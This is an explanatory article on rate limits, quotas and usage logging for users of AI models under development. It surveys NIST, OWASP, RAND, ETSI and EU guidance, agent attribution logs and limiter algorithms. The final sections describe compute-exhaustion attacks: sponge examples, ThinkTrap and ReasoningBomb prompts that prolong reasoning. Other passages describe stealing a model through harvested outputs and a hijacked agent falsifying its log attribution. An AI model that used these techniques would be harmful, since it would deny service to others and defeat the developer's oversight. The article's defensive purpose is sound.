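# Rate limits and resource monitoring for users of AI models under development

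## What the control is and whom it covers

Rate limits and resource monitoring are security controls on the use of a computer system. A rate limit caps how much a user may do per unit of time, for example 60 requests a minute. A quota caps the total that a user or group may hold or consume over a longer period, such as 5,000 hours of chip time a month. Both caps depend on monitoring, which records who used what. Companies that sell access to AI models apply these controls to their customers. Developers can also apply them to users of models under development. A model is under development if its developer is still training it, testing it or preparing it for release. The term also covers finished versions that only the developer's staff or a few selected outsiders can use.

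### The NIST recommendation

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) advises organisations to "monitor, track, and limit resource usage and rates for AI model users" while a model is in development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published it in July 2024 as SP 800-218A, where this recommendation is numbered PO.5.1.R1. "Usage" suggests totals and "rates" suggests speed, so the recommendation plausibly covers quotas as well as rate limits.

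SP 800-218A adds AI-specific advice to NIST's general framework for writing secure software and follows that framework's numbering. PO stands for "Prepare the Organization", a group of practices. Practice PO.5 covers secure development environments, and task PO.5.1 is to separate and protect each environment, including those where staff train models and build and test software. R1 is the first of six recommendations under that task. The other five are to keep sensitive data in approved environments, give each component only the access it needs, watch training pipelines and stored models for changes, configure each environment securely, and search for passwords and keys left in readable text. A cap on users is therefore another way to protect the development environment. Booth and colleagues do not present it as a way to control costs or share scarce chips, although it can do both.

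An "R" marks something an organisation should do, and a "C" marks something it should consider doing. Limiting users is an R, but separating execution environments from one another is only a C, even though separation is half of the task's title.

The task has "High" priority, which Booth and colleagues define as critically important for the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. Of the publication's 48 tasks, 21 have this rating, so it sets this one apart less than the definition suggests. The rating applies to the whole task, so it does not show how much weight NIST gives to rate limits compared with, for example, restricting access. Booth and colleagues offer the ratings as a starting point for organisations to set their own.

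The same caution applies to the threats that NIST links to the task. NIST takes them from a list of ten vulnerability types in applications built on language models, which the security nonprofit OWASP published in 2023. For PO.5.1 it cites four:

- prompt injection, in which text fed to a model tricks it into following an attacker's instructions
- model denial of service, in which someone overloads a model until others cannot use it
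- excessive agency, in which an AI system has more power to act than its job requires
- model theft

NIST does not match each recommendation to a specific threat. Caps apply most directly to denial of service and to model theft carried out through queries. Prompt injection and excessive agency fit better with the neighbouring advice on separation and restricted access.

NIST sets no threshold, does not list the resources to count and gives no technique for counting them. Booth and colleagues describe their recommendations as the "what" and mention that a later version might add examples of the "how". They also do not define "AI model users" for this recommendation. A note elsewhere in the publication, on gathering vulnerability reports, explains "users" as the firms that build or buy AI systems based on a model, but only in that context. Few such firms exist while a model is still in training,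 so a broader reading makes more sense for PO.5.1.R1, in which a model user is any person, program or AI agent that sends requests to the model or runs jobs on it.

SP 800-218A covers collecting data, then designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. It excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so PO.5.1.R1 is not advice about public services, where most experience with rate limits comes from.

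The publication does not bind private developers, so a developer that sets no caps breaks no rule by ignoring PO.5.1.R1. Non-governmental organisations may use the publication voluntarily. Booth and colleagues call it "not a checklist to follow" but a starting point, from which organisations adapt or omit items according to their own risks.

### Who the users are

The users include researchers, who send prompts to partly trained versions of a model and reserve chips for experiments. Evaluators run structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, sometimes with thousands of questions in one batch. Data contractors, often employed by another firm, write prompts and grade answers. Outside testers from government institutes or specialist organisations get temporary access before release. Many of them do red teaming, which means trying to make the model or its safeguards fail to find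 weaknesses.

The remaining users are programs. A training pipeline is a chain of programs that prepares data, feeds it to the model and saves the results. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by making attempts and receiving scores for them, the pipeline also has the model generate large amounts of text. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Developers can have agents write code or run experiments on a model under development, and one agent may start several others. Pipelines and agents usually log in through a service account, an identity meant for a program rather than a person.

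These users are fewer than the customers of a public service, and the developer knows who they are. *Input threats*, a page in OWASP's online guide to AI security, recommends limits for each user, access key or session. Where identity is missing or unreliable, it suggests using the network address or the characteristics of the device instead. A developer should rarely need this fallback for its own staff, because it issued their accounts. Per-user limits are harder to apply to service accounts, because ten researchers and forty agents may share one, and a cap on the account then applies to their combined use.

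Users inside the developer are also more trusted, and many of them have deeper access. A customer typically sends text and gets text back, while a researcher may be able to inspect the model's internal computations, run a version without safety training, or open the files that hold its weights, the model's learned numbers. One stolen researcher account can therefore expose more than many customer accounts, and a request limit will not help if the thief can copy the weights. Some outsiders get part of this access too. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to internal activations and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories also undertake to weigh the security risk of such access.

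The workloads are also irregular. An evaluation team may not use a model for a week and then send it 50,000 requests in an afternoon because a release decision is due the next morning. On a public service, such a burst from a quiet account would look like someone harvesting the model's answers. Red teamers' prompts also look like attacks, because red teamers have permission to attack the model. The EU chapter officially backs some of this use by calling for evaluation teams to have compute budgets for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Thresholds that suit ordinary customers would block much legitimate work inside a developer, but thresholds high enough to allow all of that work might block little else.

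### Where other guidance puts the control

Most other guidance applies rate limits to models already in service. OWASP classes them as a runtime control against input threats, its term for attacks in which someone crafts inputs to a deployed system. It intends the limits to slow down attackers who need many interactions with a model and to leave time for detection. The attacks it lists include searching for inputs that defeat a safeguard, extracting training data and copying a model from its answers. OWASP estimates how many queries different attacks take, and recommends a cap on total use as well as caps on each user, in case attackers divide the work among several accounts. Much of this reasoning should also apply to a model under development, since the number of queries an attack takes does not depend on whether the model has been released. The thresholds may not apply, for the reasons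 above.

RAND, a US research organisation, sorts its advice by stage. Its *Baseline Security Controls* describes the "operate" phase as the integration of trained models into applications and workflows. For this phase, RAND lists two relevant controls for models integrated into a company's internal products, and it lists the same two for external products. One restricts the number of requests from each source within a set period. The other monitors and adjusts the allocation of resources so that no user or request consumes too much. These controls would cover an in-house coding assistant that runs on an unreleased model, as well as the employees who use it.

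For the development phase, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists 11 controls on training and evaluation, such as isolating training environments, restricting access and watching for anomalies in the training process. None of the 11 is a rate limit or a quota. They are a selection from a fuller list in an appendix, so the omission reflects RAND's emphasis and does not show that RAND opposes such limits. Neither RAND nor OWASP has any authority over developers, so following their advice is voluntary.

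Two European documents of 2025 come closer to NIST's position. The first is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard that ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted in December. Its section on secure development requires developers that offer a programming interface to "external customers or collaborators" to apply controls against attacks through that interface. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of access, which makes it harder for an attacker to reverse engineer a model or to poison it quickly with bad data. On a natural reading, an outside tester who reaches an unreleased model through an interface would count as a collaborator. The developer's own researchers would not, and only ETSI's general requirements on access control and separate development environments apply to them.

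"Shall" makes the provision mandatory for anyone who claims to meet the standard, but no general law requires developers to make that claim. The standard's catalogue entry in Estonia, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no underlying directive or regulation. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this duty does not apply to AI companies. ETSI also exempts academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them. The standard's forerunner, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), was also voluntary.

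The second European document, the EU's safety and security chapter from July 2025, explicitly covers unreleased models. Signatories promise to harden the interfaces through which people and programs access unreleased model parameters (weights), and the chapter names output rate limiting as one method. The purpose is only to make the parameters harder to steal. Signatories also promise to check at least every six months who has access, and to limit how many people can bypass the hardened interfaces. Both this measure and ETSI's are narrower than NIST's sentence, which covers every model user and any resource.

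The chapter has the strongest legal backing of these documents, though only indirectly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the binding rules of the EU's AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement by the European Commission was due to begin a year later. Providers may show compliance by other means, so a company can satisfy the Act without limiting output rates. The *Safety and Security Chapter* is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Its security commitments do not apply to a model if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable one.

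In the United States, NIST has revised much around PO.5.1.R1 without adding to it. In December 2025 it published a draft of version 1.2 of the parent framework, as NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page records. The two new practices that NIST presented with the draft concern continuous improvement and reliable software updates, not rate limits. More relevant is a plan to write "overlays", versions of NIST's large catalogue of security controls that it tailors to particular kinds of AI system. One of them would serve AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the idea as a mapping from the catalogue to the practices in SP 800-218A, which could finally supply some of the missing "how". In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed this overlay as a proposed use case. (The "Super Intelligence" in the title comes from an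 executive order of September 2026 that told agencies to stop writing "Artificial Intelligence".)

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, updated its catalogue of AI controls in 2026. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Thirteen of them are in the model security domain, which covers topics including unauthorised access and the protection of weights. Bregkou's account of what is new does not mention rate limits. It lists mappings to the EU AI Act and two NIST publications, but not to NIST's SP 800-218A. Companies can use the matrix to assess themselves or to seek certification from an outside auditor, and the pressure to adopt it comes from customers who ask for the certificate. Its audience includes developers, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) address organisations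 that develop, train and distribute models.

### Four quantities to cap

NIST's phrase "resource usage" does not specify what to count. Requests, tokens, GPU-hours and bytes cover most of what a model user can consume. A request is one call to the model. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved or used for one hour. Bytes measure data, and those that leave the protected environment matter most here. An egress limit caps how many bytes can leave per unit of time.

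A developer needs more than one of these caps because usage can be high by one measure and low by another. A thousand requests of 100 tokens contain as much text as one request of 100,000 tokens, but they count a thousand times as much toward a request limit. A training job that occupies 256 GPUs for a 60-hour weekend uses 15,360 GPU-hours and may send no requests to any model service. Copying a file of weights to an outside server uses no tokens and almost no GPU time, so only a count of bytes would register it.

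AI agents are harder to limit by counting model use, because an agent can do damage through other systems while using the model only modestly. OWASP therefore recommends caps for each agent and session on tool use, calls to outside services and workflow steps. These caps are in effect request limits, applied at the tools as well as at the model.

The guidance documents also address different harms. RAND links its request limit to overload and abuse of the service, and doesn't list model theft with them, while ETSI is concerned with reverse engineering and poisoning. Giving each quantity its own table row resolves part of the disagreement.

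| Quantity | Harm that a cap addresses |
|---|---|
| Requests | Attacks that need many attempts; one user flooding the model and shutting others out |
| Tokens | Very long or costly requests; bulk collection of answers in order to train a copy of the model |
| GPU-hours | Runaway jobs; hijacked accounts that run someone else's computations; one team taking chips that others need |
| Bytes leaving the environment | Theft of weights, training data or other large files |

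## Recording who uses which resources

Each count of requests, tokens, GPU-hours or bytes needs an amount and a name, and the name is usually harder to get right.

### From login to log entry

Suppose a researcher wants to test a partly trained model. The researcher logs in with a staff account, and the login system records the time and whether the attempt succeeded. The researcher then creates an API key, a secret string that a script sends with each request. The model service uses the key to look up the account and project, runs the model, and logs the number of input and output tokens.

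Public services provide the best-documented examples. OpenAI offers its customers an audit log with nearly 150 types of event, including successful and failed logins, new API keys, and new permissions for checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. OpenAI's *Usage* reference page describes counts of requests, input tokens and output tokens, which a customer can break down by user, key, project and model. These counts are totals for a period, so they are enough to check a quota but not to reconstruct a single request. They cover customers' use, and OpenAI may meter its own staff differently.

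Reconstructing a request requires a more detailed log entry. Under the heading MONITOR USE, OWASP suggests logging the time, user and session, the input, the model version, the processing time, any errors, the output, and any filtering. It also suggests recording which machine processed the request and whether the environment was for production or testing. The model version matters especially before release, because a training run may save a new checkpoint every few hours, and one checkpoint may refuse a request that the next one answers.

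To run a training job, a researcher submits a script to a scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. The scheduler records the account, the chip type, and when the job started and stopped. A job that holds 64 chips for 30 hours uses 1,920 GPU-hours. If the chips spend half that time waiting for data, a developer that counts only busy time will record 960, so the developer has to note in the log whether the figure includes idle time.

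The two entries might look like this:

| Field | Model request | Training job |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Researcher | Researcher |
| Means of access | API key | Cluster login |
| Model version | Checkpoint 41 | New version, starting from checkpoint 41 |
| Amount | 3,200 tokens in, 450 out | 64 H100 chips for 30 hours |
| Time | Monday 14:02, for 6 seconds | Monday 09:00 to Tuesday 15:00 |
| Started by | Researcher's script | Researcher's AI agent |

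### Why the name can be wrong

A log entry can contain a valid identity and still not show who is responsible. If five researchers use the same API key in their scripts, the log records all their usage under one user, and revoking the key cuts off all five. Shared service accounts have the same problem because their names identify a pipeline, not the person who last changed its settings.

Anthropic's guide *Monitoring usage* covers a feature that lets staff call on Claude, the company's AI model, in a shared chat channel. Claude works there under the organisation's shared identity, so Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request.

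Agents add more steps between the person and the work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that hands a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log contains B's call but nothing about A. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for this problem, in which every call passes its identity check but nobody can trace it to a task that a human authorised. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity-software company, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Strata has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figure is not specific to AI developers.

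Investigators can try to work out afterwards which task an action belonged to by matching times, but this is guesswork when several tasks overlap. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary logs cannot settle the question even in principle. If one agent works on two tasks at once, different ways of dividing its actions between them can fit exactly the same log. Their example is faulty, since the two divisions it contrasts split the six actions into the same two groups of three, but the argument still holds. Any of the actions could belong to either task unless something in its log entry identifies the task. The system therefore has to record the task when the action happens.

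### Linking work to the person who started it

The usual repair is to give each record its own identifier and that of its parent, the record that started it. Here is an invented chain:

| Record | Parent | Identity in the log | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Researcher | Starts agent A |
| 2 | 1 | Agent A | 400,000 tokens |
| 3 | 2 | Agent B | 2.1 million tokens |
| 4 | 3 | Cluster service account | 1,920 GPU-hours |

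The parent column lets the developer trace record 4 back through records 3 and 2 to the researcher and count all the work against one quota. Without it, the GPU-hours would be attributed to a service account, and the researcher would seem to have used almost nothing.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample record built this way. It has separate identifiers for the whole workflow, the current step and the step that called it, and it records the identities of both agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that identifiers should distinguish between running copies of an agent. Otherwise, forty copies of the same coding agent would appear in the records as a single agent.

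Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already produce such chains of records, though tracing is off by default. When it starts a second agent, that agent's records nest under those of the first. Anthropic explains that the whole chain appears as one trace, with the model name and token counts for each model call. Command-line programs that Claude Code launches also inherit the trace identifier, but they appear in the trace only if they read the identifier and produce their own records. If an agent submits a training job, the chain would end at the submission command unless the scheduler copied the identifier into its own record.

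An empty parent-agent field is ambiguous. *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Last9, says the field is absent for the main session and for agents that session starts directly. In another system, the same blank might mean a record went missing. Mishra and Sharad cite this ambiguity as an objection to simply adding an identifier to existing logs. They also want rules on who may issue identifiers and how each one ties to a logged-in user. If an agent could fill in its own parent-agent field, a hijacked agent could attribute its work to someone else.

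A trace may also be too short-lived to cover a whole assignment. An agent that fails on Monday and tries again on Tuesday may produce two traces for the same assignment. Mishra and Sharad therefore propose giving each assignment a lasting identifier, separate from the record of which step caused which. When an agent passes on part of its work, the new assignment gets its own identifier and a link to the old one.

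*Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain. For resource use, weighting this fraction by consumption would make sense. If 99 small requests have complete chains and one job of 1,920 GPU-hours does not, the unweighted score is 99%, even though nearly all the chip time has no known owner.

### The Dean and Larsen log format

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) contains the most detailed public design for a company-wide log. It proposes that AI companies log all their computing work and regularly publish how they divide it between uses such as research and serving customers. An independent auditor would verify the figures. The log is meant to let outsiders check a company's promise to slow down its development of more capable AI, rather than to improve security.

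The format is a proposal, not a description of how any company keeps its logs today. In a post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Every entry would give the GPU-hours used. The other fields depend on the type of work:

| Field | Research and development | Serving customers | Internal model use | Monitoring |
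|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner | API key or login authorisation | API key | Owner |
| Chip type | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | No | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes, unless the input is under zero data retention |
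| Whether the work feeds into training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links to other work | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it | None | Research jobs it launched | The work it monitors |

Under zero data retention, the company does not keep the text of prompts and answers. "Monitoring" here means AI systems that check other AI work, such as classifiers that look for misuse. "Internal model use" includes evaluations, coding agents and the text that models generate during reinforcement learning, so one reinforcement learning run may produce entries of two types.

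Dean and Larsen illustrate the format with invented rows. In one, a user called mchen runs a training script on GB200 chips for 96,000 GPU-hours. In another, someone with an internal API key uses a model called m6-preview to process 6.2 million tokens on H100 chips.

The second row records the kind of use that NIST's recommendation is about, but it contains only part of a key and doesn't identify a person, so the developer needs a separate, current list of who holds each key. Entries for internal model use also link forward to the research jobs launched, but not back to whoever started the use. Research entries link in both directions but lack a model field, so an investigator would have to work out from the code and datasets which model a job trained. The format also omits request counts and bytes leaving the environment. These omissions matter more to a security team looking for one account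 than to an auditor studying how a company divides its chips.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes between checking that a company's visible work matches its claims and checking that no work is hidden. A developer's security team could do the second check by comparing the usage log with the stock of chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips offers 24,000 GPU-hours a day. If the log accounts for 21,000 and idle or broken chips for another 1,500, the remaining 1,500 are unexplained and may be due to a faulty meter or a job that bypassed the scheduler.

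### Converting tokens and chips to one unit

Logs of tokens and GPU-hours don't by themselves show which user consumes most. Suppose user A sends 100 requests, each with 200,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. User B sends 10,000 requests, each with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and one unit is the cost of one input token, the totals are:

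| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 10,000 |
| Input tokens | 20 million | 5 million |
| Output tokens | 50,000 | 2 million |
| All tokens | 20.05 million | 7 million |
| Cost | 20.25 million units | 15 million units |

B makes a hundred times as many requests, but A uses almost three times as many tokens and costs 35% more. B would cost more than A if an output token cost more than about 7.7 times as much as an input token.

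Caching can also change the order. A model service can save its work on text it has processed and reuse that work when the same text is sent again. Suppose A's requests all begin with the same 200,000-token document, and reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. A's cost then falls to 2.43 million units, far below B's. OpenAI's main count of input tokens includes cached ones, so the count for A would be 20 million with or without caching. Separate fields for cached and uncached tokens show the difference.

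Chip time is harder to convert because the ratio between two chips depends on the work. Dean and Larsen would express all chip time in a common unit such as "H100-equivalents", the number of hours Nvidia's H100 chip would need for the same work. IFP, a US think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, so a conversion based on arithmetic treats them as equal, even though the H200 is better at running finished models.

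In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI now compares chips with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Even for arithmetic alone, a chip's advertised speed is a poor guide to the speed it achieves. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the advertised figure is a theoretical maximum and compares poorly across chip designs.

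The ratio used to convert hours between chips can determine whether a user is over quota. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 but runs agents 3.5 times as fast. A user who spends 1,000 hours on it has used either 2,000 or 3,500 H100-equivalent hours, and only the second figure exceeds a quota of 3,000. It is therefore safer to log the chip type and actual hours, and to convert them only for a particular quota or report. Dean and Larsen's format allows this, and they want companies to publish their conversion ratios. Developers that rent chips from several cloud companies also have to reconcile different usage reports, for which CSET has argued for a standard format.

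### Privacy, retention and tampering

A usage log also records people's work. Timestamps alone can show that a researcher works at night, and a project name can show what they are working on. Prompts reveal much more, including the methods of outside testers.

A log can show who used a resource without storing the text of prompts. The system that Mishra and Sharad propose records which assignment an action belonged to, what kind of action it was and which file or service it touched, without reading the content. Claude Code's traces also leave out prompts and the content of tool calls by default. Without the text, though, an investigator may see that a contractor sent 50,000 requests but not whether they were arithmetic questions or attempts to defeat a safeguard. OWASP suggests redacting, hashing or summarising some fields, which preserves part of the evidence. A developer could also store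 the text separately, keep it for less time and let fewer people read it.

Stored text is a security risk too. Someone who steals a large archive of an unreleased model's answers can train a copy of the model on them without sending the original any requests, so no rate limit would apply.

OWASP says only that logs should be kept long enough for analysis and in compliance with laws and contracts. It expects record-keeping over several years, citing the EU's AI Act and DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms. The cited article of the AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, so neither law sets a period for a developer's records of research on an unreleased model. OWASP also recommends a way to suspend routine deletion during an investigation, since an attack may be discovered just before the relevant entries expire.

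Someone who misuses a model may also try to edit the log. To guard against this, OWASP proposes that the logging system compute a hash of the input, the output and details such as the model version, then sign it with a secret key. A hash is a short code that is computed from a piece of data and changes if the data changes. An independent service adds the time, so that even the holder of the key cannot backdate an entry. OWASP wants all these parts in one signed record because a model can give different answers to the same input. To reproduce the behaviour of a model under development later, the developer must also keep the checkpoint.

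Signing each log entry does not reveal whether someone has deleted an entry. Numbering the entries consecutively helps, because a missing number can then point to a deletion. In event logs that Anthropic offers for its desktop software, the numbering restarts when a session resumes after a pause, so a lower or repeated number is not necessarily a sign of tampering.

OWASP advises storing records of agents' actions where the agents cannot modify them. Claude Code, however, sends its usage records from the user's side, and users can turn some of them off unless an administrator has locked the settings. If the script that supplies login details for the export fails, no records arrive from that session until the script works again. A developer that also logs at the model service can find the missing sessions by comparing the two sets of token counts.

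## Limiting requests, tokens and cost per request

A usage log records what users of a model have done. A rate limiter keeps running counts of the same activity and uses them to accept, delay or refuse each new request. The simplest limiters count only requests, which is enough for many web services but not for language models, where one request can cost a hundred times as much as another.

### Four ways to count requests

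Suppose the limit is 600 requests a minute. A fixed-window limiter counts each user's requests, refuses any after the 600th, and resets the count to zero when the next minute starts. But if a user sends 600 requests at 12:00:59 and another 600 at 12:01:00, the model receives 1,200 requests within about two seconds, even though neither minute exceeds the limit.

A sliding-window limiter counts requests over the last 60 seconds, so there is no boundary between minutes to exploit. It stores the time of each accepted request, deletes entries older than a minute, and accepts a new request only if fewer than 600 entries remain. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a program that manages requests from AI agents. The program holds excess requests until the oldest entry expires instead of refusing them. The drawback of a sliding window is that it may need to store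 600 timestamps for each user. A version that uses less storage keeps only the counts for the current and previous minutes, and assumes that the previous minute's requests arrived evenly. Fifteen seconds into a minute, it adds three quarters of the previous count to the current one.

A token bucket allows short bursts but limits the long-run rate. Each user has an imaginary bucket that holds up to *b* credits and refills at *r* credits per second. (Engineers call these credits "tokens", hence the name, but they have nothing to do with tokens of text.) The limiter stores only the number of credits and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, it follows three steps:

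1. Multiply the seconds since the last update by *r* and add the result to the credits, up to the maximum of *b*.
2. If there is at least one credit, deduct it and accept the request.
3. Otherwise, refuse the request.

A user starts with at most *b* credits and gains at most *rt* more in *t* seconds, so the limiter accepts at most *b + rt* requests in that time. With a capacity *b* of 100 and a refill rate *r* of 10 per second, a user can send 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in the first minute. A user who keeps spending credits as they arrive can send 600 in each later minute. A developer who wants to allow no more than 600 requests in any minute has to keep *b* + 60*r* at or below 600, for example with a capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 8.3 per second.

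A leaky bucket smooths out bursts by holding requests in a queue and releasing them at a constant rate. When the queue is full, the limiter refuses new requests. If the queue holds 100 requests and releases 10 per second, a burst of 100 takes 10 seconds to clear, even if the model is otherwise idle. Some engineers also use the name for a version without a queue, which behaves like a token bucket.

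The four limiters sound similar when described by their average rate, but they expose the model to very different peaks:

| Limiter | Most requests reaching the model in 2 seconds | In 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 600 a minute | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Sliding window, 600 a minute | 600 | 600 |
| Token bucket, 100 credits, refill of 10 a second | 120 | 700 |
| Leaky bucket, release of 10 a second | 20 | 600 |

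A token bucket, which allows short bursts but limits the average rate, often suits the irregular workloads at an AI developer best. If the bucket holds 50 requests and refills at 10 per second, a researcher can send 50 prompts at once without waiting, while an evaluation team with 50,000 requests needs about 83 minutes.

### Reserving tokens before the answer exists

A language model first reads a request's input, processing many tokens at once, and then writes the output one token at a time. An output token therefore usually takes more computing resources than an input token (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*). Caching also makes the work of reading vary. *Fairway* (Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reading work left to do can differ by up to 100 times between requests in the same queue.

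Public services deal with this by applying several caps at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Anthropic's limits for paying "Tier 1" customers as 50 requests, 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens and 8,000 to 80,000 output tokens a minute. At the lowest output limit, a customer who sends all 50 requests in a minute can receive an average of 160 tokens per answer. Anthropic and OpenAI report reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards its answer, as a separate part of the output.

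A limiter can count the input tokens before the model starts, but not the output tokens. Output length depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and when the model stops, as *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) points out. If the limiter charged only for tokens that already exist, a user could start a hundred long requests at the same moment and pass every check. The usual solution is to reserve the maximum and refund the rest:

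- reservation = input tokens + maximum output tokens
- refund = maximum output tokens − actual output tokens

Suppose a user has 100,000 tokens left for the current minute and sends two requests, each with 20,000 input tokens and a maximum output of 30,000. The limiter reserves 50,000 tokens for each and refuses a third request. The first answer is only 2,000 tokens long, so the limiter returns the unused 28,000. That is too few for another request of the same size, but enough if the user lowers the maximum output to 8,000.

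*Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a working system of this type. Its gateway, the program that receives requests before the model does, accepts a request only if the input and the maximum output fit within the user's remaining allowance. If the user sets no maximum, the gateway assumes a default. The gateway reports the actual consumption when the answer is complete.

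When a call fails, it is harder to decide how much of the reservation to return. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, releases the whole reservation if it is certain that the call never started. If the connection broke and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used. Agent libOS also separates reservations from a preliminary check, which reserves nothing, so two agents could both pass the check and then together exceed the allowance.

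Reservations waste capacity when users set careless maximums. Someone who requests one-word answers but allows 30,000 tokens for each will hit the limit almost at once. A limiter could instead count a predicted length against the limit and correct it later. Sheng and colleagues tested a predictor that averages the lengths of a user's last five answers. Predictions let more requests through, but users can exceed their limits, which is more tolerable when the limit is meant to share chips than when it is a hard limit on spending.

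### Caps on simultaneous requests, length and time

Token limits miss the memory that a request occupies while it runs. The model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the text so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Cunningham gives the size of this store, the KV cache, as

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

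A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes of cache for each token. If a service has 200 GB of chip memory free for the cache, it can hold about 610 requests of 1,000 tokens each, but only 6 requests of 100,000 tokens. Six users with long documents could therefore fill the memory while producing few tokens per minute. For this reason, Cunningham gives each user three separate allowances, for example 100 tokens per second, 2 GB of cache and 4 simultaneous requests.

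A cap on new requests can increase the total work done. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) simulated a service that received 300 requests a second and accepted every request that fit in memory at that moment. As the answers grew, the memory overflowed, and the service had to evict saved results. A cap of five new requests per processing cycle ended the evictions, cut average latency by 18.9% and raised throughput by 28.3%. The cap was chosen by searching the values from one to ten for this workload, so another workload would need a different cap and might gain less.

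Each request also needs its own limits. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common programming mistakes, advises developers to always set a maximum output length, waiting time and number of retries. Defaults can change without notice, which makes experiments harder to repeat. These limits are especially useful for a partly trained checkpoint, which may not have learned to end its answers and can repeat the same sentence until the service stops it.

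A time cap catches requests that hang without producing anything, which a length cap misses. Unlike a length cap, though, it can give different results depending on how busy the service is. An answer that takes 20 seconds at night may take two minutes in the afternoon, so a 60-second cap would cut it off only in the afternoon.

### Inputs that make a model compute for longer

The simplest way to overload a model is to flood it with ordinary requests, an attack that MITRE D3FEND's *Excessive Queries* describes. Request limits work well against a flood from one account but badly against inputs that make the model compute for unusually long, because an attacker needs only a few of them.

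In *Sponge Examples* (2020, revised 2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced inputs designed to make neural networks use more time or energy. Two texts of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. For example, a language model splits the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens, the same word with one typing error into 7, and a 16-character string with a slash after each letter into 16. To find inputs that used the most time or energy, they started with random texts, measured how much each one used, and bred new inputs from the pool over many rounds. The inputs they found often raised a language model's energy use and response time about 30-fold. One 50-character input increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

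Shumailov and colleagues assumed that the attacker faced no rate limit. As a defence, they proposed that operators plan for the most resources an input could use instead of the average. Reserving the maximum output for each request applies the same principle.

Attackers can make a single request use more compute on newer models, because a reasoning model may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. *ThinkTrap* (2025) searched for prompts that prolong this reasoning, using only the access a normal customer would have. The attack cut throughput to as little as 1% of its original level while staying well below the ten requests a minute that public services typically allowed. This is a worst case, and a service with thousands of chips should withstand a single attacker better. A developer that runs an unreleased model on a handful of machines has less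 spare capacity.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding prompts with the same effect. Waiting for a very long answer after each attempt would have made training slow, so they built a small predictor that estimates the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds. This step requires access to the model's internals, which many of a developer's researchers have but customers do not. Across ten models, the prompts produced an average of 18,759 output tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary prompts did.

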